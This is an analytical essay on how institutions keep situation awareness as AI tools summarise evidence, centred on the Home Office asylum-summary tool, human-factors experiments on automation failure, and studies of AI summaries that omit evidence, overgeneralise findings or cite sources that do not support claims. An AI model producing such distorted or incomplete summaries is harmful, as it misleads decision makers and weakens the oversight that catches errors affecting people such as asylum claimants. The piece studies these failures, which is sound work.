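# Keeping societal situation awareness as AI mediates more information and decisions

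## What situation awareness means for a person and for an institution

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is going on around them, what it means and what will probably happen next. The term comes from military aviation. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have used it to explain why competent people who supervise automated equipment can fail to notice that it has gone wrong. Organisations now face a similar problem, because ministries, courts, hospitals and newsrooms increasingly learn about the world through AI mediation, in which an AI system selects or summarises evidence, recommends decisions or acts on people's behalf. Societal situation awareness is how well a society's institutions and public can together notice, understand and anticipate what matters, including failures of the AI they rely on.

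In Britain, for example, officials at the Home Office, the interior ministry, decide asylum claims partly from an interview transcript that can run past 50 pages. In 2024 the department tested a tool that uses a large language model to summarize the transcript. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), decision makers who had the summary got through the transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. Technical specialists read every summary before any decision maker used it, and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. In April 2026 the department gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers, and the specialists switched to checking a sample of the summaries.

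If a claimant mentions once, on page 31, that soldiers came back for her brother after she fled, and the summary leaves it out, who would notice?

Answering a parliamentary question about faulty summaries on 28 April 2026, Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, said that decision makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and that the tool cannot decide one (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, 2026). But Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a critical briefing for parliamentarians, point out that caseworkers have no duty to check the summary against the transcript. Caseworkers in the pilot also could not check it quickly, because the designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the software simple. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, adds that the 23 minutes saved came from transcript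 review, and concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This conclusion goes a little further than the data, because some users described the summary as a refresher, which can save them from rereading a transcript they have already read.

The claimant would notice errors in the AI summary of her interview if she could see it, but she is never shown it or told that it exists. She may correct only the record of the interview itself. Illingworth found in official disclosures that specialists have checked 203 summaries since the rollout and failed 45 of them, or 22%. Their marking form includes a score for leaving out the most important facts, but a low score on that item alone cannot fail a summary. An inbox for reporting errors received seven reports in four months. The Open Rights Group, which is campaigning to have the tool suspended, estimates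 in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that 0.3% of the summaries produced from April to July were checked, and notes that no independent inspection has taken place. It estimated the total number of summaries from average caseloads. Since the tool became operational only on 27 April, the true share may be nearer 0.4%, which is still very small.

No published record shows that an omission of this kind has decided a claim, but the case does establish that the department has few ways of finding out. In the pilot, a sample of decisions passed quality review about equally often with and without the tool.

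### Three levels of awareness

Mica Endsley, the engineer who gave situation awareness its standard definition in 1988, divides it into three levels. Level 1 is perception of the relevant elements in the environment, level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American review of research on people who work alongside AI, uses her scheme throughout.

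A pilot perceives that the airspeed is falling and the nose is rising. She comprehends that the autopilot is holding altitude without enough thrust, and she projects that the wing will stall within seconds unless she adds power. In a ministry, the same steps take months and involve several offices. An analyst perceives that judges are overturning more refusals for one nationality than they did last year. Someone comprehends that the AI summaries keep omitting a kind of evidence common in those claims. Someone then projects that other refusals from the same period will also fail on appeal and that the backlog will return. Awareness can fail at any of these steps. For example, a ministry may have the appeal statistics but wrongly attribute the increase to a change of mood among the judges.

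In both examples, people also need to be aware of the machine. According to the National Academies committee, a system's human supervisors need to know, among other things, its current and projected performance and the information it is using.

Endsley's 2021 review found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. Critics replied that the review had included only positive and statistically significant correlations, so its selection criteria partly determined its conclusion. An older complaint is that the concept is circular, because investigators infer from a bad response that the operator had lost awareness and then cite the lost awareness to explain the response. This complaint applies to much accident reporting, but less to experiments that measure what people know separately from how well they perform. An institution that wants to know how aware it is will also need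 to measure the two separately.

### What automation leaves for people to do

People lose situation awareness partly because automation changes their job. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued this with examples from industrial process plants and flight decks. She observed that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves them whatever he could not work out how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, without the easy work that gave them the practice to manage the hard parts.

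Bainbridge looked first at what happens when an operator has to take over from the automation. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in the fewest possible actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching the automation may handle the plant like a novice, just when something has already gone wrong. His knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, because people build and keep such knowledge by using it and seeing the results. He also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who must act at once has no time for this. She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on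 the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Monitoring an automatic system is no easier than taking over from it. Vigilance studies since 1950 have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log helps less than managers hope, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control also hides a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

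Bainbridge argued that if engineers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator monitoring it cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly. He can only ask whether its decisions look acceptable, relying on the same judgement the engineers thought inadequate. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

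All this is argument supported by a handful of studies, though later experiments with operators tested several of the claims. Some of it transfers poorly to desk work. The half-hour limit, for example, applies to watching for rare signals, not to a caseworker reading a transcript. The argument about practice applies more closely. Reading long interviews for the detail that matters is the routine part of deciding asylum claims, and a summary removes some of that reading. The caseworker must still judge whether the claimant is telling the truth, but after doing less of the reading.

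### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's position relative to a loop, the repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Someone in the loop makes or approves each decision before it takes effect. Someone on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, and can step in. Someone out of the loop either has no part in the decision or is formally in charge of it but has no current picture of what the system is doing. Human-factors researchers usually mean the second case when they describe the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have only been watching automation respond more slowly and less well when they must take over.

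These labels describe a formal arrangement, and a person can hold the position without the awareness that should go with it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer signs off but cannot in practice judge independently, for example because they lack time, evidence, or authority.

The National Academies committee does not expect people on the loop to be able to intervene before an error occurs when an AI system works too fast, or through too much data, for anyone to manage by hand. They may still be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves, which the committee calls working in an outer control loop. The inner loop handles single cases, while people in the outer loop manage the rules for all cases, using results such as error rates, complaints, samples and reversals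 on appeal. The committee was writing about military operations, and it listed how to achieve good awareness from this position as a question for further research.

The Home Office has both loops. Its caseworkers are in the loop for each claim, and the specialists who sample summaries form an outer loop around the tool. But an outer loop can correct only what it measures. If specialists cannot use the marking form to fail a summary for leaving out a crucial fact, managers can learn little about omissions from the failure rate, however many summaries the specialists read.

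### From a crew to an institution

Endsley extended her definition to groups in two ways. Team situation awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness that his or her own responsibilities require, so a team falls short if one member knows something but the member who needs it does not. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which members have the same picture of the things they all need to know. For example, a surgeon and an anaesthetist need different information most of the time, but they need the same information about blood loss.

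Applied to asylum casework, the definition leaves out the claimant, who knows about the soldiers and the brother but is not on the team. Institutions often depend on people in her position, such as patients, taxpayers and litigants, who have the best evidence of an error but no role in the process that would use it.

A rival school holds that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and tools. It starts from Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), which describes how the crew of a US Navy ship fixed its position near land. Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, another wrote them down, and a plotter drew the lines on a chart, so no one person did the whole calculation. From 2006, Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues built on this with a theory of distributed situation awareness, in which people and equipment hold different information about a situation and need compatible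 views rather than identical ones. On their account, an investigator should focus more on whether the right information reached the right part of the system in time than on what each person had in mind.

The distributed view is attractive for institutions because ministries keep much of their knowledge in files, databases and procedures, which a study of individual minds would mostly miss. The objection is that a chart holds information without understanding it. The transcript on file contains the sentence about the brother, so in one sense the Home Office "has" it even if nobody reads page 31. The distributed view is the better guide to where information is held and how it moves, but at some point a person who can act on the information has to understand it, and Endsley's levels still apply there.

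Institutions also exchange information with the public, which a cockpit crew mostly does not. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues borrow a model from 1960s political science that treats an institution as processing information in three stages. In the input stage, people send in demands and facts through votes, petitions, lawsuits or ordinary contact with officials. In the processing stage, the institution sorts and weighs this input and makes a decision. In the feedback stage, it tells the public what it decided and why, in a form people can understand and contest, and their response becomes new input. The researchers call the model a simplification because real activities often belong to more than one stage.

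Most of the argument concerns how the stages connect. Inputs have to affect the processing, and feedback has to be clear enough for people to correct mistakes. AI can weaken these connections by flooding the input channels, moving the processing into opaque systems, or making decisions harder to audit, even while each stage appears to work. For example, an asylum claimant may give a full interview, have her case decided by a trained official, and receive a reasoned letter. If she is refused because an AI summary of her interview left something out, she can appeal, but she cannot identify the cause, and the people who maintain the tool may never learn of the omission.

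Kasneci and Kasneci take this furthest. They argue that the gravest AI failures may be those that weaken the means by which people and institutions detect, contest and correct error. They call those means society's error-correcting capacity, and propose that safety reviews assess it by asking, for example, whether staff can trace a claim to its source, whether experts can override the system and whether the organisation learns from near misses. A hypothetical example shows why this capacity deserves attention apart from accuracy. Suppose an office makes 100 errors in 10,000 files and its reviewers catch 90, so 10 get through. It then adopts an AI system that makes only 50 errors in the same number of files, but 25 get through because the reviewers have stopped opening the originals and catch only half.

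Their article is a perspective piece without new data, and they do not claim to know how common such failures are. They also do not compare these failures with other kinds, so "gravest" is a judgement. By the same calculation, a system that made only five errors would leave the public better off even if nobody checked anything. An institution needs evidence to know which case applies, and one that has let its checking lapse is badly placed to gather it.

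### Where the analogy breaks

Some of the differences between a ministry and a pilot favour the ministry. A cockpit has two people in it, while many people see a ministry's work, so a colleague, a lawyer, an appeal judge or a reporter may notice a mistake that one caseworker misses. But having many observers can also lead each to rely on the others, or can spread the odd files so thinly that nobody sees enough of them to notice a pattern.

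Institutions are slow to get feedback on their mistakes. A pilot who misreads the aircraft learns of it within seconds or minutes, but a department that wrongly refuses a claim may not learn of it until a hearing months later, and it may never learn that it wrongly granted one. By the time anyone needs to ask what the files were like before summaries were introduced, the staff who remember may have left, whereas Bainbridge's veterans at least stayed in the control room as their skills faded.

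Individuals and institutions can also have different incentives to notice failures. Pilots are aboard the aircraft, so they want to know about a fault as much as their passengers do. A department under pressure to clear a backlog gains from speed and suffers little when an error harms a claimant. Looking hard for failures may bring it only embarrassment, and the theory of situation awareness does not cover observers who would rather not find them.

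The largest difference is that an institution has no single moment of takeover. Human-factors research developed around the handover, when the autopilot disconnects and a person has the controls. In a ministry, reliance on summaries grows file by file, no alarm sounds when they get worse, and no one person takes over. However, a ministry can usually stop. Bainbridge separated processes that operators can simply shut down from those, like an aircraft in flight, that they must keep stable while they work out what is wrong. Casework is nearly always the first kind. When specialists withdrew summaries in the Home Office pilot, those cases went ahead in the ordinary way. Stopping causes delay, and it remains possible only while the department has staff who can work from transcripts at the old pace. For these reasons, findings from cockpits and control rooms are best treated as hypotheses until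 they are tested in institutions.

### What has to happen for a failure to be corrected

In an institution, correcting a failure takes several steps, spread over people and time. The failure has to leave a trace, and someone has to notice the trace and understand what it means, which are Endsley's first two levels. That person has to report it to someone with the power to change things, who then has to act. If each of these five steps succeeded four times in five, independently of the rest, only about a third of failures would be corrected.

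In one American case, the sequence worked late and through journalists rather than a planned channel. In March 2025 an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, wrote an AI tool to flag dispensable contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found that the tool judged each contract on roughly its first 2,500 words. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. By then, officials had cancelled at least two dozen of the more than 2,000 contracts it flagged, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The department said that its own staff reviewed contracts several times before any cancellation, and nobody outside can tell how much the flags influenced the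 decisions. Many employees told reporters that they could not see who made the final decisions.

The trace in that case was the code and the list of flagged contracts. A source gave both to reporters, who showed them to half a dozen specialists able to say what was wrong. The asylum case also left a trace, because the transcript stays on file. But the person best able to spot what is missing from the summary is not allowed to read it.

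## How automation affected operators' awareness in experiments

Bainbridge argued that people who only watch a machine will be unprepared to take over from it. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested this by automating a task to different degrees, letting people work that way for a while, and then making the automation fail. They measure how well people recover and how much they know about the situation.

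The experimenters wanted to explain incidents like one in 1985, when an engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust so well that the crew did not realise how near its limits the aircraft was. Once the autopilot was no longer in control, the aircraft rolled over and fell thousands of feet before the pilots recovered it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) cites the case as an example of the out-of-the-loop problem. The crew may have been tired, trusted the autopilot too much, or lost track of what the aircraft was doing because they were not flying it, and an accident report seldom shows how much each such cause contributed.

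### Watching instead of deciding

Endsley and Esin Kiris tried to separate them in an experiment published in 1995. Participants made decisions in a simulated car-navigation task. The experimenters varied how much control participants kept and how much went to an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. Some participants decided unaided. For others, the system made recommendations, chose an option but needed their consent, or chose an option and acted on it unless they vetoed it. With full automation, the system decided and acted alone. Then the system failed and everyone had to decide without it.

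People who had worked with more automation took longer to decide after the failure, and their situation awareness had been lower. The loss of awareness was greatest under full automation and smaller where people had kept some control. Workload ratings did not differ reliably between the conditions, so overload is an unlikely explanation.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness most likely fell under automation because people process information more passively when they follow someone else's decision than when they make their own. They also considered whether people stopped paying attention, from boredom or complacency, and whether automation changed the feedback they received. Participants under automation understood less of what the basic facts in front of them meant for the task, but they could still report those facts, which they would probably have missed if they had stopped looking.

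This is an inference from the pattern of results, but it fits the generation effect, an older finding in psychology that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. NASA training slides on why operators cope badly with automation failures use the same effect to explain why a pilot may see that something is wrong without understanding what. If the effect carries over to casework, a conscientious official could read every line of an AI summary and still understand the claim less well than if she had put the account together herself, and telling her to pay more attention would not fix that.

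### Which part of the task the machine does

Kaber and Endsley next asked whether it matters which part of a task a computer takes over. Thirty students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. Nobody could eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

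The researchers divided the work into monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one, and carrying it out. They defined ten ways of sharing these functions, from fully manual to fully automatic. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times at unpredictable moments, for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times to ask the student what was going on.

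While the automation worked, it helped students most when they made the decisions and the computer carried them out. When it failed, students who had been carrying out actions themselves, one box at a time, regained control faster than those who had been queuing up boxes for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley suggested that the students who queued boxes had been thinking about future boxes and had overlooked the failure.

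The awareness results contradicted those of the navigation experiment. Students understood the state of the task better when the computer helped select the option or selected it alone. In the full report of the experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber also reported lower workload in these conditions. The students apparently had more time to look at the screen because they had fewer decisions to make.

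The two experiments are compatible if automation frees attention and the outcome depends on how people use that attention. These students had nothing else to do, so they could focus it on the boxes. The advantage disappeared in later studies that added a second task. Office staff nearly always have a second task, since managers usually buy such a tool so that staff can handle more cases.

A task with coloured boxes is very different from the work of a government department, and the experiment's design may also understate the problem. People who see three failures in ten minutes learn to expect another. In experiments of this kind, people are often bad at catching the first failure and improve after it, but someone supervising a reliable system may go months without seeing one.

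### The four stages and the degree of automation

Researchers need a common scale to compare experiments on cars, aircraft and boxes. They usually use the one Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, which divides the path from information to action into four stages that a machine can perform: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, software might draw attention to an abnormal symptom, combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and deliver the drug through an automatic pump.

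The machine can do more or less of the work at each stage. At the selection stage, for example, it might list several treatments, recommend one, or order one unless the doctor objects. The degree of automation rises when the machine works at later stages or does more at a given stage.

The scale ranks levels of automation without measuring the distance between them, and sometimes it can't rank them. Software that recommends a treatment as well as a diagnosis is clearly more automated than software that only diagnoses. But nobody can say whether a complete automatic diagnosis without treatment advice is more or less automation than a hint about treatment without a diagnosis.

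The asylum summary tool automates the first two stages, because it selects statements from a transcript and condenses them. It would also automate the third stage if it recommended refusing the claim, and the fourth if it issued the refusal letter.

### What eighteen experiments show together

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They tested what Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues restate the prediction that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but worsens performance when it fails, because people have lost situation awareness.

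The experiments measured such different things that the researchers worked with rankings. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which shows how closely two rankings agree. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, two at a time. Tau is 1 if performance is better with more automation in all three pairs, and −1 if it is worse in all three. If performance is better with more automation in two pairs and worse in the third, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or .33. The researchers treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties, then averaged tau across experiments.

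| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.242 | not significant |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but only the benefit in routine work is firmly established. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the direction they predicted. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, and the findings on failure and awareness would then miss the usual threshold of .05. Results on awareness also varied, with four of the 11 experiments finding no effect and two finding an improvement. Tau uses only rankings, so it shows how consistently performance fell after a failure but doesn't measure the size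 of the drop.

The meta-analysis may understate how much automation reduced workload. It counts the experiment with the boxes as one where workload rose strongly with automation, but Endsley and Kaber reported that workload was lower when the computer did the selecting. If this is a sign error, correcting it would bring the average workload effect to about −.38 and make it statistically significant.

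The most important result for designers comes from six of the experiments, which compared automation that analyses information with automation that selects an action. In these, the benefit in routine work was larger than average, and the correlation with performance after a failure was −.90, against −.337 overall. The researchers suggested that people who still choose the action themselves keep the understanding they need when the automation fails. They advised that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery matters. They also rejected the older advice that a medium degree of automation is best, because they found no degree below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks.

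The −.90 is less solid than it looks because it averages the results of just two of the six experiments, the only ones that measured how people performed after the automation broke down. Both came from the same Berlin group, and two of its members helped write the meta-analysis. The idea is plausible and consistent with the navigation experiment, but other laboratories need to test it.

AI summaries are also not necessarily safe just because they recommend nothing. Treating them as safe for that reason assumes that a person still has a real choice to make after the machine has analysed the information. If a summary leaves out the only evidence for granting a claim, the official may be free to decide either way but have no reasonable option except to deny it.

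### When automation is worth its failures

Automation can lower average costs even when each failure is expensive, if failures are rare enough. Suppose that handling a case by hand costs 10, counting staff time and the harm from ordinary mistakes. With automation, it costs 4 when the system works and 200 when it fails. If a share p of cases fail, the average cost is 4(1 − p) + 200p, or 4 + 196p, which is less than 10 when p is below 6/196, about 3%. The average is about 8 at a failure rate of 2% and about 14 at 5%.

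The loss of 200 per failure depends partly on how quickly staff notice and repair the failure. If they have lost track of the situation and respond so slowly that the loss rises to 400, automation is worthwhile only at failure rates below about 1.5%. If they catch failures early and the loss falls to 100, it is worthwhile at rates up to about 6%. Keeping people aware can therefore be as valuable as making the system more accurate.

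The same calculation can compare two degrees of automation. Suppose a more automated system costs 2 when it works and 400 when it fails, while a less automated one costs 4 and 200. The more automated system costs less on average only if fewer than about 1% of cases fail. Above that rate, the less automated system costs less, even though it is slower when nothing fails.

Managers also have to know p. Suppose 4% of cases fail, but staff notice only half of the failures. The managers see a rate of 2% and calculate an average cost of about 8, well below 10, when the true cost is nearly 12. An office that can no longer notice failures will therefore tend to conclude that its automation is worthwhile.

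### Whether the trade-off holds for professionals

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt how far the lumberjack effect applies to skilled work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. Two tested air traffic controllers or airline pilots, and the other two tested military personnel, in one case on work outside their speciality. Only one of the four measured how people coped after the automation failed, and the meta-analysis recorded no effect in that experiment.

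Jamieson and Skraaning reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight crews of three professional operators worked in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. They used a computerised procedure system, which guides a crew through its operating steps, at four degrees of automation. While the crew was testing pressure relief valves, one stuck open. The same valve caused trouble again during a later disturbance and after an automatic reactor shutdown, and the crew had to close a second valve to stop the plant losing coolant. The degree of automation made no reliable difference to how fast or how well the crews responded, but their scores on the study's measure of awareness rose with automation.

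Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test. The relief valve failed but the procedure system kept working, and automation that works could well help a crew handle a fault elsewhere. They also objected to the awareness measure, which was based on operators' ratings, after the scenario, of how important various readings had been. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Eight crews were too few to establish that an effect was absent, and the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during failures. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation. Even so, Wickens and colleagues conceded that whether the effect applies to complex work "remains an open issue".

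Jamieson and Skraaning then added data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis much more statistical power, and again found no effect on response time or performance. In 2024, Endsley disagreed with Wickens about the valve, because many real automation failures begin with a fault in surrounding equipment, but she accepted his other criticisms. She added that after the first stuck valve the crews would hardly have been surprised by the next. She also cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and judged that 58% involved lost awareness among people who were out of the loop.

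Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews had not simply learned the solution, because some never found it and others found it late or did not apply it again when the problem returned. They justified the questionnaire by saying that nobody has fully validated a measure of awareness for control rooms. They also argued that the lumberjack model predicts an effect of automation in general, so its supporters cannot defend it by listing special conditions whenever the effect fails to appear.

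Endsley's accident list shows that experienced professionals can lose track of automated systems, with terrible results. It cannot show that more automation makes this happen more often, because it leaves out the flights on which automation prevented an accident. The nuclear study is good evidence that automated procedures need not harm a trained crew's response to a fault in the plant, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the procedures themselves are wrong. Both kinds of fault matter in an office that uses AI summaries. A summary might help an official notice that two documents conflict, but the same official might never notice that the summary had misquoted one of them.

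### Endsley's ironies of AI

Few of these experiments involved anything like a modern AI system. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023), an essay marking 40 years since Bainbridge's article, extended the argument to machine learning. Endsley started from what she calls the automation conundrum: the more extensive and reliable automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to have the awareness they need to take over. She then added five ironies.

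Endsley's first irony is that AI is still not very intelligent, so people will have to make up for its weaknesses. This is now the most outdated of the five. She wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase the information in its database and predict likely next words, and that machine learning performed poorly in novel situations. Current systems solve mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve and complete long software tasks on their own. But they still make mistakes, and the other four ironies get stronger as AI improves.

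People understand a system less well as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive. Traditional automation follows rules that an engineer can read, but a machine-learning system has no such rules, so users have to learn from experience what it does well. Endsley expected this to be especially hard because the system would keep learning while in use. Most language models do not, but their suppliers replace them with new versions, which creates much the same problem for users. A caseworker who has learned what one version tends to leave out may be wrong about the next.

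Capable AI also weakens the habits people use to protect themselves. Someone who knows she has lost track of a situation will slow down and look for more information, but people are poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley's review of 37 studies found very little correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they actually were. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the Autopilot driver-assistance system improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Both reports may be accurate, because a driver with Autopilot can use the spare attention to look around or can let her mind wander. Her awareness therefore varies more than before, and she may not notice when it is low.

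Endsley also argued that more intelligent AI is less transparent, which makes it harder to know its biases and when not to use it. Overseers are supposed to correct for these biases, but people tend to start from a machine's recommendation and then look for evidence that supports it, so the AI's biases can affect the overseers' judgement.

The last irony is that a fluent, confident answer can remove the cues people normally use to decide how far to trust information, such as its source, its age and whether other evidence conflicts with it. Endsley cited a test from early 2023 in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. That result is weak evidence about current systems, many of which now search the web and link to their sources, restoring some of the missing cues. But the links help only readers who open them, because a sentence that misreports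 its source reads as smoothly as an accurate one.

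## Reading AI summaries instead of the sources

Every summary leaves things out, and most omissions don't matter. A summary fails when it drops or changes something that would have affected the reader's decision. Suppose a government asks the public for evidence about the water industry, and five workers at one treatment plant each write that their managers have switched off an overflow alarm. Their warning can be lost at several points on its way to the minister.

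### How a summary changes the evidence

The summariser first has to choose what to include, and five responses among 50,000 are easy to drop, especially for a system that looks for common patterns. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test of this with 18 language models. For each of two questions, one on tariffs and one on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans and had the models summarise them. Another AI model then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. Opinions from people who believed that most of the country disagreed with them scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions that software picked out as unusual, such as the view that tariffs help restart conversations about race, scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. Randomly chosen groups differed by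 no more than 0.002, so the gaps are real but small. The scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48). The researchers compared the models only with each other, so a human summariser might have done no better.

Next, the summariser groups what is left. It might put the switched-off alarm with complaints about old pipes under "poor maintenance", which is accurate but doesn't tell an inspector that there is an alarm to switch back on. Staff at Itad, an evaluation consultancy, describe this problem in *The Evaluators guide to generative AI* (2026), after trying an AI tool called CoLoop on their interviews. The tool transcribed the interviews with only minor mistakes. Staff had hoped it would also replace labelling passages by theme, but it oversimplified, and its themes were inadequate for the questions they had to answer. This evidence comes from one firm's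 trial of one product.

Rewording can then remove uncertainty. If one of the workers thinks, but has not checked, that a second plant has done the same, the AI may write that two plants have done it. It may also generalize too far, for example by writing that alarms across the industry are unreliable.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts to measure how often the summaries drew broader conclusions. They counted a conclusion as broader when the summary dropped a quantity, moved a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One original text reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary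 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, although the original conclusion did not mention safety.

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20% already contained a broad conclusion. The share rose to 46% in DeepSeek's summaries, 65% in ChatGPT-4o's and 89% in LLaMA 3.3's. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised DeepSeek's share to 87% and ChatGPT-4o's to 80%. For full-length medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries specialists wrote for other doctors. However, summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, so the problem is not inevitable. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and some of the changes it counted would mislead few readers, such as "coffee did not increase" becoming "coffee does not increase".

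A summary can also cite a source that does not support the claim. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, looked for this and other faults in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), a follow-up to earlier work by the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Almost half had at least one significant problem. A third had serious problems with sourcing, and a fifth had major inaccuracies, such as invented or outdated information. The companies have since replaced the models behind their assistants. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, because the assistants compete with them for audiences.

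### Why omissions are the hardest fault to notice

A sceptical official who reads in a summary that two plants have switched off their alarms can look up the claim or phone the plants. But if the summary doesn't mention the alarms, she can notice the omission only by reading the responses or by already knowing about the alarms.

Checking a summary for omissions takes longer than checking its claims. A one-page summary of a 50-page file might make 20 claims, and a reviewer who knows where to look could check them all in half an hour. To rule out an important omission, she has to read all 50 pages. Software that links each claim to its source makes the claims quicker to check, but it doesn't link to passages the summary leaves out. An office short of time will therefore tend to check only the claims in its summaries.

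The British government, for example, has used a tool called Consult to analyse public consultations, in which it invites anyone to comment on its plans. The Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for the civil service, made the tool. Consult reads all the responses and proposes a list of themes for each question. Officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more themes. A dashboard shows how often each theme came up and lets officials open the original responses. These counts serve the same purpose as a written summary, since officials no longer have to read every response.

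The tool's first live test was a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, with about 2,000 responses. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) report that reviewers checked every response and made no changes to the themes Consult had assigned in 60% of cases. Their corrections hardly changed the ranking of themes, which is reassuring if the aim is to learn what most people think.

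Consult was much worse at identifying responses that did not fit the list. Reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, and Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", so Consult had missed a reason that a person found. The 793 figure overstates the problem, because reviewers sometimes used the label by mistake or to mark a negative tone. But they also found that Consult had initially identified most of the missing themes, then lost them when it condensed a long list into a short one.

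The incubator now lets officials choose themes from the long list, and this may have helped. In a later test on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about disability benefits, reviewers marked only 4.5% of responses "None of the above", according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The incubator concluded that the list covered every common theme. About 3,200 responses in the sample still made a real point outside the list. Consult could not assign "None of the above" in this test, so without a reviewer it could only have put those responses under themes that did not fit, or under none.

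### What the scores from the water review measure

Consult's largest published job was in 2025, for the Independent Water Commission's review of how the government regulates water companies in England and Wales. According to the UK government's October 2025 press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The release describes Consult as at least as accurate as people and credits it with helping to speed up the government's decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

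The evidence for that claim includes a measure called the F1 score. For a single response, precision is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

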